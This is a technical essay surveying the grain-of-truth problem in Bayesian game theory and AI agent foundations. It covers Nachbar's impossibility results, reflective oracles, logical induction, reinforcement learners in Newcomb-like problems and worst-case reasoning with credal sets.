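Game theorists ran into the same difficulty in games where no player simulates another. They wanted to explain why people who play the same game many times should reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players who choose best replies will come close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives positive prior probability to the strategy the other is actually using. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that satisfying this condition requires a large class of strategies that also contains the Bayesian agents whose priors cover the class. Finding such a class is called the grain-of-truth problem.

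Nachbar's example is Matching Pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. Suppose each player thinks the other is always showing heads, always showing tails, or choosing at random with equal chances every round, and gives all three some probability.

None of the three is a best reply to such beliefs, because none uses what a player learns. After seeing heads in the first round, the first player knows that the other is either always showing heads or choosing at random. Showing heads from then on is the best reply to a player who always shows heads, and does as well as any other choice against one who chooses at random. The second player reasons similarly and shows the opposite of what the first player showed. So each adopts a strategy that the other considered impossible.

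Suppose both players show heads in the first round, so the first player wins. From then on, the first player shows heads and the second shows tails, and the first player loses every round. After the second round, the first player has seen the opponent show both heads and tails, which leaves random choice as the only hypothesis. Heads and tails do equally well against a random opponent, so the first player has no reason to change. Under these strategies, whoever wins the first round loses all the others while believing that the opponent is tossing a fair coin.

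Adding hypotheses to the prior doesn't solve the problem. Nachbar calls a set of strategies neutral if it treats both players alike, doesn't favour one action over another, includes trivial variants of each strategy, and meets some similar conditions. One example is the set of strategies that computer programs below some fixed complexity can carry out. He proves that in Matching Pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many other games, no beliefs allow players both to learn to predict every strategy in a neutral set and to find a best reply within it. Any deterministic strategy you might adopt loses every round to some strategy in the set. If you could learn to predict that opponent, you would stop playing the losing strategy, so it was never a best reply to your beliefs.

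If you allow more complicated opponents, you need a more complicated strategy to exploit what you learn about them, just as the agent with 1,000 hypotheses became slower when it acquired another. Nachbar (1997), the published version, concludes that each player chooses a strategy the other was certain would not be played. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003) extends the result to players who randomize and accept a nearly best reply, so tolerating small errors doesn't remove the conflict. Nachbar credits the statistician Philip Dawid with a similar observation from 1985, that the forecasts of a Bayesian who considers a broad range of processes are themselves a process more complicated than any in that range.

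Nachbar doesn't claim that learning must fail. If two players in Matching Pennies each start out certain that the other is choosing at random, both can choose at random and be right. But they have to start in equilibrium, and learning was supposed to explain how players get there.

*Impossibility of predicting* (2012) shows that in some very simple games where players are unsure of each other's payoffs, the players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium.

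Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's requirement is too strong because players only need to learn to predict optimal play, not every strategy in the set. Under the weaker requirement, the conflict disappears in many of the games Nachbar considered, including coordination games, where both players want to make matching choices. This helps less with a predictor like the coin-tossing environment above, which contradicts whatever the learner forecasts and isn't trying to play well.

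*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) restates the problem in terms of regret. Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that achieves low regret against everything in the class may not belong to it. So if Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's may have to be outside it, and Alice then faces an opponent her prior excludes. Kosoy and Pathak consider finding a general and natural class without this defect an open problem, despite progress with reflective oracles, which *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses.

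### Descriptions that contain themselves

Some readers of the infra-Bayesian literature reject the claim that an agent can't contain a complete description of itself. A program called a quine prints its own source code without containing a second full copy of it. An agent could likewise store a compressed description of a world that includes the agent. One commenter suggests leaving a blank where the description will go, compressing everything else, and putting the result in the blank.

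This can't work for every possible world. Suppose a world consists of ten bits, and four of them make up the agent. The other six bits have 64 possible arrangements and the agent has only 16, so it can't have a different state for each arrangement of its surroundings. The commenter accepts this, but answers that an agent only has to compress the worlds it is likely to encounter. Real worlds have a lot of regularity, so this is a good objection to any argument based on size alone.

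Compression doesn't resolve the argument about time, though. A ten-line program can run for a century, so an agent that knows the predictor's program may still be unable to finish running it before having to choose. Compression doesn't help with the coin-tossing environment either, because the proof there doesn't depend on the length of a hypothesis.

Another objection, from a commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, is that you can sometimes learn which hypothesis is true without being able to compute what it predicts. For example, a machine might take a network of points and lines and return the size of either its largest clique (a group of points that are all joined to each other) or its largest independent set (a group in which no two points are joined). You know it measures one of these, but not which. Nobody knows a fast way to calculate either number for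 large networks. But you can give the machine a network of 50 points in which every pair is joined. It will return 50 if it measures cliques and 1 if it measures independent sets, so you learn which one it measures after one query.

Kosoy replies that this is true but mostly immaterial. Outside contrived examples, she says, hypotheses that are too hard to evaluate rarely belong to a class that is easy to learn. She thinks it extremely implausible that anyone could find a class that is practical to specify and feasible for an agent to learn, and that also contains an exact description of the real universe. People build learning algorithms because they can't write down most of what they want the algorithm to know, so the class has to be very broad.

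That is her judgement about which classes are realistic, and she offers no proof. It seems right about the whole universe, but a predictor in a known game is a narrower case and may resemble the machine. A few well-chosen trials could show that the box is full whenever your policy is to take it alone, even if you could never run the predictor yourself. However, someone who has identified the machine's rule still can't say what number it will return for a large, irregular network.

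### What a missing hypothesis does

If the truth is missing from an agent's prior, the agent may become more confident without becoming more accurate. A simple example is a learner that assumes a fixed bias for the coin whose runs double in length. The table shows what the learner believes at the end of each run.

| Tosses so far | Run just ended | Heads so far | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
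| 3 | 2 tails | 1 | 0.400 |
| 7 | 4 heads | 5 | 0.667 |
| 15 | 8 tails | 5 | 0.353 |
| 31 | 16 heads | 21 | 0.667 |
| 63 | 32 tails | 21 | 0.338 |
| 127 | 64 heads | 85 | 0.667 |

Although the forecast never settles, the learner grows surer of whatever bias it currently believes in. After 127 tosses, it assigns a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 to the coin favouring tails, and about 1 in 31,000 to the next ten tosses all being tails. The next 128 tosses are all tails. Anyone who knew the pattern could win a lot of money by betting against this learner at odds it considers fair.

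The learner would do much better if it only had to predict the result of each toss. It switches its prediction roughly a third of the way through each long run, so it would be right about two-thirds of the time. How much a missing hypothesis harms the agent therefore depends on how the agent uses its forecasts.

One response is agnostic learning, which gives up on having the truth in the prior and asks only that the agent do nearly as well as the best strategy in some chosen class. Kosoy and Pathak argue that this rarely works well outside simple prediction tasks. When a learner must choose among actions and sees only the results of the one it took, the known guarantees limit its regret, or shortfall from the best strategy, to an amount that grows with the square root of the number of strategies in the class. Making the class a million times larger therefore multiplies this limit by a thousand,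 and for infinite classes, provably no guarantee is possible. In reinforcement learning, where actions also affect later situations, they say that agnostic learning usually needs a prohibitive amount of data.

### Learners that compare actions

Many reinforcement learners have no prior over environments. Value-based learners instead keep an estimate of the reward from each action in each situation, usually choose the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes try another. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what such learners do when rewards depend on the policy as well as the action.

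Their predictor knows the probability of each choice you might make, but not how your random draw will come out. If you take one box with probability x, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability x. With the usual prizes, the payoffs are as follows.

| Probability of taking one box | Average from one box | Average from both | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $950,000 | $951,000 | $950,050 |
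| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.05 | $50,000 | $51,000 | $50,950 |
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A learner that takes one box 95% of the time correctly finds that taking both pays $1,000 more. So it takes both more often, and the predictor fills the box less often. Taking both still pays $1,000 more at every stage, so the learner keeps moving down the table until it earns only $1,000.

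Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if a learner's policy settles down, it settles on a ratifiable one. A policy is ratifiable if, given that you follow it, every action you might take under it has the highest expected payoff available. The theorem covers any learner that in the end nearly always chooses the action with the highest estimate, and whose estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. If the policy weren't ratifiable, such a learner would eventually notice that another action paid more and move away from the policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always taking both boxes. Always taking one box isn't ratifiable, because a player known to do so would get $1,001,000 by taking both just once.

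The policy may never settle. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death goes to the city where he expects to find you, and your best policy is to choose each of two cities with equal probability. A common kind of learner picks the action with the highest estimated value except for occasional random trials, so it can't give the cities equal probability and keeps switching. Bell and colleagues also tested learners that shift gradually towards better actions, using a version with unequal payoffs. These learners reliably found the best policy, which was to go to one city two-thirds of the time, if they reduced their experimentation slowly enough.

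The theorem describes what happens eventually, which can take a very long time. At x = 0.95, a single payoff typically varies by about $218,000 around its average. The options' average payoffs differ by $1,000, and you would have to try each option roughly 95,000 times before the typical error in the measured difference fell to that size.

Self-driving cars may face the same problem. Suppose a company tests careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days, and other drivers can't tell which one is in use. Careful driving may do better in the test. But once other drivers know that every car of that make is careful, they cut in front of them, and journeys take much longer than they did in the test.

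Aryal and colleagues cite this work as a reason to go beyond ordinary value learning in policy-dependent environments. It supports that, but it isn't evidence against Bayesian probability, because the learners have no hypothesis in which their policy affects the contents of the box. Such a hypothesis is short and takes little compute. The learners fail because they keep only one number for each action, which can't represent that hypothesis.

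### Which predictor ordinary learners can handle

Kosoy, who is otherwise critical of ordinary methods, writes that virtually any reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm learns to take one box if Newcomb's problem is repeated. This seems to contradict Bell and colleagues, probably because the two sources are discussing different predictors. Bell and colleagues note in a footnote that in most versions of the problem, the predictor foresees the action you actually take, with some fixed accuracy, and you can't surprise it by randomizing. The payoff then depends only on the action, as in any ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. If the predictor is accurate, the learner soon finds that one box pays far more than two, and takes one.

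An earlier experiment fits Kosoy's claim. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that standard learning algorithms learned the actions with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. It contrasts this learning approach with causal decision theory and suggests combining the two.

The two predictors differ only in how they treat a learner's experiments. Suppose a learner has settled on taking one box but takes both as an experiment. If the predictor foresaw that trial, the opaque box is empty and the learner gets $1,000. If the predictor knew only that the learner nearly always takes one box, the opaque box is probably full and the experiment looks like a success. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, because a program can make choices that are random for practical purposes, but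 anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities.

In their version, a learner that stops experimenting can also keep taking one box, provided it is already doing so when it stops. Their theorem then requires only that all the actions it still takes be equally good, and a policy with a single action always meets that requirement.

Experimenting with whole policies is safer. Suppose a learner commits to taking one box, then to taking both, for a thousand rounds each, and lets the predictor know the policy each time. It will record an average of $1,000,000 for the first policy and $1,000 for the second. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners that value policies this way come to prefer the best of those they consider. They also mention newer methods that estimate a policy's payoff from its description, so that the learner needn't try every policy, but they leave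 open how practical these methods would be.

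## Enlarging the prior so that it contains the predictor

For your prior to contain a predictor that runs a copy of you, you need a class of hypotheses that already contains the agents who reason with that class. Adding hypotheses one at a time doesn't work. Since 2015, researchers have built several such classes that still use single, exact probabilities.

### An oracle that answers questions about itself

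In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can query and that answers at once. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines one for programs that can toss coins and that output 0 or 1. A query specifies a program and a threshold p. The oracle must answer yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and no if that probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. An oracle that always meets these conditions is called reflective because the program in the query may itself use the oracle.

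A program can ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

| Chance that the oracle says yes | Chance that the program outputs 1 | Answer the conditions require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Always yes |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | Always yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Any odds |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | Always no |
| 1 | 0 | Always no |

Only the middle row is consistent, so every reflective oracle answers this query yes or no with equal probability, and the program outputs 1 half the time. If the program asks about a threshold of 0.8 instead, the oracle must answer yes 20% of the time, so the program outputs 1 exactly 80% of the time. If the program repeats the original query 1,001 times and outputs the opposite of the majority answer, the only consistent probability of a yes is still 1/2.

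For one such program, a graph shows why a consistent answer must exist. As the oracle's chance of saying yes rises from 0 to 1, the program's chance of outputting 1 changes smoothly. The required answer jumps from no to yes at the threshold, but because the oracle may randomize there, a vertical line joins the two levels. The program's curve must meet that line or one of the levels.

Fallenstein and colleagues apply this idea to all programs and thresholds together. They start with a list of all the oracle's answer probabilities and every program's output probabilities, then define which lists may follow it when the oracle satisfies its conditions and each program advances one step. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some list may follow itself, and that list describes a reflective oracle. The theorem requires that the average of any two permitted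 successors also be permitted, which would fail at the threshold if the oracle had to answer a definite yes or no.

### Several consistent answers

A reflective oracle lets an agent choose between two actions without simulating anyone. Suppose payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the first and second actions have expected payoffs u₁ and u₀. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when the first action is better. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and acts on the answer. Other agents in the environment may choose the same way. Each makes one query and stops, so they don't simulate each other forever.

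Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, each agent shows heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. Conversely, they prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

Conversely, a reflective oracle exists for each equilibrium of a game, and nothing in the agents' programs determines which oracle they have. Suppose two agents each pick A or B. They get 1 each if both pick A, 0.5 each if both pick B, and nothing if they differ. The game has three equilibria: both pick A, both pick B, or each picks A with probability 1/3. In the last one, each gets only 1/3 on average. An agent may therefore predict the other perfectly and still end up in the worst equilibrium.

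These agents follow causal decision theory, so they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The predictor foresees this, and they get $1,000. Their model of the predictor is correct, so they could get more only by using a different decision rule.

### A class that contains its own Bayesian members

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* uses a reflective oracle to build a prior over all the environments that a coin-tossing program with access to the oracle can generate. Some programs never finish, so their output probabilities may not add up to 1. For example, a program might output heads with probability 0.3, tails with probability 0.5, and otherwise run forever. The oracle can be asked whether the probability of heads is above a given threshold, and as the threshold rises, its answer has to change from yes to no somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. That point can serve as the probability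 of heads, with the rest going to tails. This turns every program into a proper hypothesis without anyone having to find out first which programs finish.

The paper then proves that a Bayesian's weighted average of all these hypotheses is itself in the class, and that a program with the oracle can carry out an optimal policy for any environment in the class. The class therefore contains environments inhabited by Bayesian agents who use the same class of hypotheses, so such agents can give one another positive prior probability.

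For example, an environment can contradict a learner's forecasts if it queries the oracle on whether the learner gives heads a probability above 1/2, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Suppose the learner gives this environment a probability of 0.1, and its other hypotheses together give heads a probability of 0.7. The only consistent forecast for heads is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the environment shows tails. By Bayes' rule, the learner's probability for the true environment then rises to 0.1/0.37, or about 0.27.

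Suppose that probability later reaches 0.6, while the other hypotheses still give heads 0.7. If the environment were certain to show tails, the forecast for heads would be 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the oracle would have to answer no. If the environment were certain to show heads, the forecast would be 0.88, and the oracle would have to answer yes. Neither case is consistent. The forecast must be exactly 1/2, which requires the environment to show heads with probability 0.367, because 0.6 × 0.367 + 0.28 = 0.5. The learner's hypothesis about the environment gives the same 0.367, so the learner's prior contains the truth.

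The environment in the earlier impossibility proof always showed heads when the forecast was exactly 1/2. A program with a reflective oracle can't do this reliably, because it can't detect whether the forecast is exactly 1/2. A predictor that could compute the oracle's odds, rather than just receive its answers, could do it. By the earlier proof, the learner's prior must give that predictor probability zero. The class therefore contains predictors as powerful as its members but excludes some more powerful ones.

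No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle, since a program that computed the oracle's odds about itself could do the opposite with certainty. But some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer, though it never indicates when a guess is close. At stage k, the program in the paper assigns rough answer probabilities to the first k queries. It runs the programs named in those queries for up to k steps, checks for violations of the conditions, and revises its earlier answers if it can't extend them.

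A prior that contains the truth doesn't guarantee good play, either. The paper describes two Bayesian agents who play Matching Pennies repeatedly without knowing the game. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds and the second wins one-third, although each could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern. Neither experiments, because each agent's prior gives high probability to getting nothing ever again if it departs from its routine.

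Agents can avoid this trap by using Thompson sampling. They draw one environment at random according to their current probabilities, follow the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draw again. The paper proves that if all the agents do this, then for any margin, the probability that each agent's policy is within that margin of a best reply tends to 1.

### The 2025 revision

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) revise this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Two of them, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, also wrote the earlier paper, which they now say was not fully correct in formulating or proving a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. That problem concerns Bayesian players who know the game but not each other's strategies, and who don't experiment artificially.

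The revision supplies the missing proof. It constructs a strategy in the class that, for any given member of the class, gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that member gives it. A player who uses this strategy as a forecast of each opponent will learn to predict any opponent in the class. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that, in a repeated game with known payoffs, the players eventually behave almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. The 2016 paper stated that each player must know the others are Bayesian, but the revision shows that this is unnecessary.

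Nachbar's impossibility result doesn't apply, because it requires that for every randomized strategy in the class, the class also contain a deterministic one that only takes actions the randomized one takes with at least some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues give a strategy in their class that has no such deterministic counterpart. In round t, it queries the oracle about what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so it eventually takes an action that this strategy never would.

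*Impossibility of predicting* doesn't apply either. In that result, tiny random changes to the payoffs almost never leave a player exactly indifferent between two actions, so players almost never randomize. The class has only countably many hypotheses, which rules out payoffs perturbed by arbitrary real numbers. In Matching Pennies, the oracle can complete the programs that never finish in a way that makes heads and tails worth exactly the same to a player. This answers the objection mathematically, but the players can randomize only because the oracle maintains a very delicate balance.

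The revision also shows that the class contains every environment whose probabilities an ordinary program can calculate to any desired accuracy, and that, with a suitable oracle, every environment in the class is limit-computable.

All the players must use the same reflective oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues admit that it is "hard to see" how to justify this. They speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or parts of one mind. In the game with actions A and B, suppose one agent's oracle picks the equilibrium where both choose A, and the other agent's oracle picks the one where both choose B. Each agent is certain what the other will do, both are wrong, and they get nothing. If they play repeatedly, they may recover, because the learning results require only that the opponent's behaviour fall within the class. But the class built on one oracle is countable, while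 any probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle, so some predictors that use a different oracle fall outside the class.

### Agents that predict their own actions

The Bayesian agents described so far have hypotheses about their surroundings and choose their own actions separately. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), each hypothesis is instead a "universe" that gives probabilities for the agent's own next action as well as its next observation. The agent applies Bayes' rule after acting as well as after observing, so its own actions can be evidence about other agents.

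To see what difference this makes, take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose you give probability s to a universe where the other player is your twin and always chooses as you do. In the only other universe, the other player chooses by tossing a coin. In each universe, you think you are equally likely to cooperate or defect.

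If you cooperate, the other player cooperates with probability s + (1 − s)/2, so cooperating is worth 1.5 + 1.5s. If you defect, that probability falls to (1 − s)/2, and defecting is worth 3 − 2s. Cooperating is better when s is above 3/7 (about 0.43). At s = 0.8, it is worth 2.7, compared with 1.4 for defecting. An agent that follows causal decision theory would treat the other player's chance of cooperating as 1/2 whatever it did, so it would defect.

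Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential rule partly because it allows this kind of cooperation. They also argue that agents have good reason to expect others to resemble them. AI systems may share a base model, organisms may share genes, and agents that face the same task may arrive at similar solutions. A prior that favours simple universes also favours similarity, since describing two copies takes only one program and an instruction to use it twice. They prove that with their simplicity prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. But the link can be too weak to make cooperation the better choice, as in the example above, where a player with s = 0.2 still defects.

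An agent that predicts itself isn't automatically included in its own prior. Meulemans and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, in which an agent predicts both its actions and its observations using an ordinary simplicity prior. That prior doesn't include the agent's own behaviour, and the agent fails to learn certain sequences designed to defeat it. To make mutual prediction consistent, Meulemans and colleagues therefore extend the reflective-oracle construction to whole universes. As an alternative, they offer the reflective universal inductor, a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself. They prove that it exists, but the proof doesn't provide a procedure anyone could run.

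If the true universe is in such an agent's prior, the agent's forecasts converge to the truth, and its play approaches what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions the agent never takes, so mutual defection may persist if each agent wrongly expects the other to defect no matter what. The agents reach an equilibrium based on their actual similarities only under additional conditions.

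As in Hoang's calculation, the evidential rule fails if the agent is certain what it will do. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require every possible history to have positive probability, which a prior ensures if it includes a universe where everything happens at random. But the agent's estimate for an action it almost never takes may then depend mostly on such unlikely universes, which are little help in predicting how a real twin would respond.

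### Probabilities for computations not yet run

Even if you have the predictor's program, you may not have time to run it. Standard Bayesian theory doesn't help, because it assumes you already know all the consequences of your beliefs. For example, the definition of pi determines its trillionth decimal digit, so the theory requires you to assign a probability of 0 or 1 to that digit being 7, even if you have never calculated it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) shows how to give such statements intermediate probabilities and improve them over time.

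"Logical Induction" sets up an imaginary market. Every mathematical statement, including statements about what a program will output, has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the statement that day. A theorem prover gradually outputs the statements it has proved, and traders buy and sell shares. The traders are all the strategies that a reasonably fast program could carry out. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss.

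A logical inductor has to learn any pattern that some trader could spot, because that trader would get rich if the prices kept missing it. It can learn the pattern long before the theorem prover reaches the statements in question. If no trader can find any regularity in a sequence of digits except that a tenth of them are sevens, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 10 cents. Similarly, if you can read a predictor's program but can't run it in time, the prices would come to reflect any pattern in its answers that fast programs can detect.

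A logical inductor can also cope with a predictor that reads its beliefs. Suppose each day's statement is true if and only if its own price that day is below 50 cents. Traders would buy a share in the statement if the price were well below 50 cents, because the share would be certain to pay a dollar, and sell if the price were well above, because the share would be worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 50 cents. The algorithm finds its prices with a fixed-point theorem, which requires the amount each trader buys to vary continuously with the price. A trader may buy at 49.99 cents and sell at 50.01, but it must shift gradually from buying to selling in between.

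Without that restriction, a trader could win every day, because it could tell from the tiny difference between the price and 50 cents whether the statement is true. The restriction would not apply to a predictor that can read the price exactly and bets against the inductor. Such a predictor corresponds to one that can detect a forecast of exactly 1/2, which the reflective-oracle class also excludes.

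Logical induction assigns each statement a single probability but, unlike standard Bayesian reasoning, doesn't get these probabilities by applying Bayes' rule to a fixed prior. They change as the reasoner thinks, even without any new observation of the world. At any given stage, they may also contradict one another. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation might add up to 0.97. The probabilities form an ordinary probability distribution only in the limit.

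Unlike a reflective oracle, a logical inductor is computable. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm for one, but it is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold in the long run, with no stated time by which they take effect. Different versions of the algorithm give different prices at any finite time. An agent using a logical inductor would also need a rule for turning prices into choices.

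### Whether the problem is still open

Kosoy and Pathak know of the 2016 and 2025 papers but still consider the search for a "general and natural" class of this kind open. They argue that an agent can rely on having the truth in its prior only if it is more expressive than its environment. They say this approach fails if the environment contains other agents that are similar to it or more powerful, as when Alice and Bob run similar source code or Bob can predict what Alice will do.

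This is too strong as a mathematical claim about similar agents, because agents with a common reflective oracle are equally powerful and each has the other in its prior. Their class also seems general, since it includes every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out. Kosoy and Pathak have a better case that the class isn't natural, because the construction requires separate agents to share an oracle that none of them could compute and that also selects which equilibrium they play.

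Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a solution. Kalai and Lehrer asked whether idealized players could hold consistent beliefs about one another, and Wyeth and colleagues have answered yes. Kosoy and Pathak are looking for learners that run in a practical amount of time, and none of these constructions provides one. An agent that approximated a reflective oracle would have to act on guesses that hadn't settled, and the theorems don't cover how well it would do until they had.

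Kosoy and Pathak are right about more powerful agents. A better hypothesis class wouldn't change this, because the proof that a learner's prior excludes the learner's exact opposite applies to every prior.

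## Using a set of distributions and planning for its worst member

Kosoy and Appel avoid the need for a prior that contains the predictor by letting a hypothesis specify the probabilities only partially. You state whatever you know about the probabilities as a constraint, and your credal set contains every distribution that satisfies it.

Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and you know only that at most 25 are red. Your credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability between 0 and 0.25. If you knew nothing about the colours, it would contain every probability from 0 to 1. If you had counted the balls of each colour, it would contain a single distribution, as in ordinary probability.

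### The worst-case rule

Let f(o) be what a bet pays if the outcome is o. The lower expectation of the bet, given a credal set C, is its lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set:

L(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(o) × f(o).

When there are finitely many outcomes, the minimum expected payoff always exists because the set includes its own boundary. Requiring the set to be convex doesn't change this minimum, since the average of two distributions never gives a lower expected payoff than the worse of the two.

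For the urn, a bet that pays $100 on red has a lower expectation of $0, and one that pays $100 on black has a lower expectation of $75. If you held both bets, you would be sure of $100, which is more than the $75 you get by adding their lower expectations, because the distribution that is worst for one bet is best for the other. With ordinary expectations, the value of two bets held together always equals the sum of their separate values.

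To apply the worst-case rule to a predictor, replace the single distribution P(o | π) in the earlier recipe with a set C(π), which may depend on your policy. The value of a policy is then

V(π) = min over P in C(π) of Σ P(o) × u(o),

and you choose the policy with the highest value.

Planning for the worst distribution in the set produces the preferences in Ellsberg's urn problem that no single distribution could explain. The urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions.

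| Bet that pays $100 | Lowest probability of winning | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33.33 |
| Blue | 0 | $0 |
| Not red | 2/3 | $66.67 |
| Not blue | 1/3 | $33.33 |

### Deriving the rule from preferences

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), the working paper behind their 1989 article, derives the set of distributions from a person's preferences. It makes the standard assumptions that the person ranks all options consistently, that the ranking has no sudden jumps, and that an option which is at least as good in every possible state of the world is at least as good overall. The derivation depends mostly on two other assumptions.

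You are uncertainty averse if, whenever you are indifferent between two options, you like a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, if an urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, a bet that pays $100 on red and a bet that pays $100 on black each have a lower expectation of zero. But if you toss a fair coin to decide which bet to hold, your chance of winning is 50% whatever the urn contains, so the lower expectation is $50.

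The other is certainty-independence. If you prefer one option to another, you must still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with a prize that doesn't depend on the state of the world. Ordinary expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any option, which would rule out preferring the coin toss. You are indifferent between red and black, so after mixing each half-and-half with black, you would have to be indifferent between the coin toss and black alone. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this stronger requirement ignores hedging. A fixed prize can't act as a hedge, so they keep the requirement only for mixtures with a fixed prize.

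They prove that a person's preferences satisfy these five conditions exactly when the worst-case rule, applied with some utility function and some closed convex set of distributions, yields those preferences. If the person prefers some options to others, there is only one such set.

The theorem assumes aversion to uncertainty but doesn't show that anybody ought to have it, so a defender of ordinary probability can reject that condition. The set also doesn't have to match the evidence, so someone who knows nothing about the urn may choose as if the proportion of red balls were between 40% and 60%. Gilboa and Schmeidler mention a second reading, in which the set contains every possible distribution in a statistical problem. Their conditions then imply the minimax criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 considered it reasonable when a prior distribution doesn't exist or the experimenter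 doesn't know it.

### A bet on one of two questions

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a bet against a predictor to argue for credal sets. Two yes-or-no questions have four possible combinations of true answers, each with probability 1/4. The predictor asks you one of the questions, and you may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. The predictor is good at predicting both the true answers and your bets.

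Bob is a Bayesian with one joint distribution over the true answers and the predictor's choice of question. He assumes that his bet doesn't affect the true answers. Whichever question he hears, he must assign either yes or no a probability of at least 1/2, so he expects to gain at least ½ × $1.10 − ½ × $1 = $0.05 by betting on the more likely answer, and he always bets.

Suppose Bob would bet on yes for either question, and the predictor knows this and the true answers.

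| True answers | Question the predictor asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | Either | +$1.10 |
| Yes, no | The second | −$1 |
| No, yes | The first | −$1 |
| No, no | Either | −$1 |

Bob wins only if he would have been right about both questions, which has probability 1/4. His expected result is 1/4 × $1.10 − 3/4 × $1 = −$0.475. Any other fixed pair of answers has the same expected result, because it is right about both questions in only one of the four cases.

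Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set contains every joint distribution that gives each combination of true answers a probability of 1/4, with no restriction on how the predictor's choice depends on them. For any pair of answers she might give, the set includes a distribution in which the predictor chooses as in the table, so betting on both questions has a worst-case expected value of −$0.475. Betting on only one is slightly worse, at −$0.50, because in the worst case the predictor asks that question only when she would get it wrong. Declining is worth zero under every distribution in the set, so Ingrid declines.

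### Other ways out of the bet

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes Bob's situation as a Dutch book, which is a series of bets that guarantees a loss. The term is loose here, because Bob wins a quarter of the time. If he gives the same answers in 100 independent rounds, his chance of finishing ahead is less than one in a million, but not zero.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) constructs a similar trap and then a true Dutch book. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. She has put $3 in each box she predicted you wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. The box you buy holds money only if she was wrong, so buying loses you $0.25 on average. A causal decision theorist buys anyway. They must think at least one of the boxes has a probability of 1/2 or more of being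 full, and since buying it can't change what is inside, they expect to gain at least $0.50 after paying the price.

To make the loss certain, the seller offers the day before to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer expects to buy a box the next day and lose $0.25 on average, so they pay. They could have turned down both offers and lost nothing.

An evidential decision theorist, who also uses ordinary probabilities, buys neither box. Bob can avoid his losing bets by assigning a separate distribution to each of his policies, as in the recipe for Newcomb's problem. If he thinks the predictor will behave as it does in the table, he values every policy of betting on both questions at −$0.475, so he declines.

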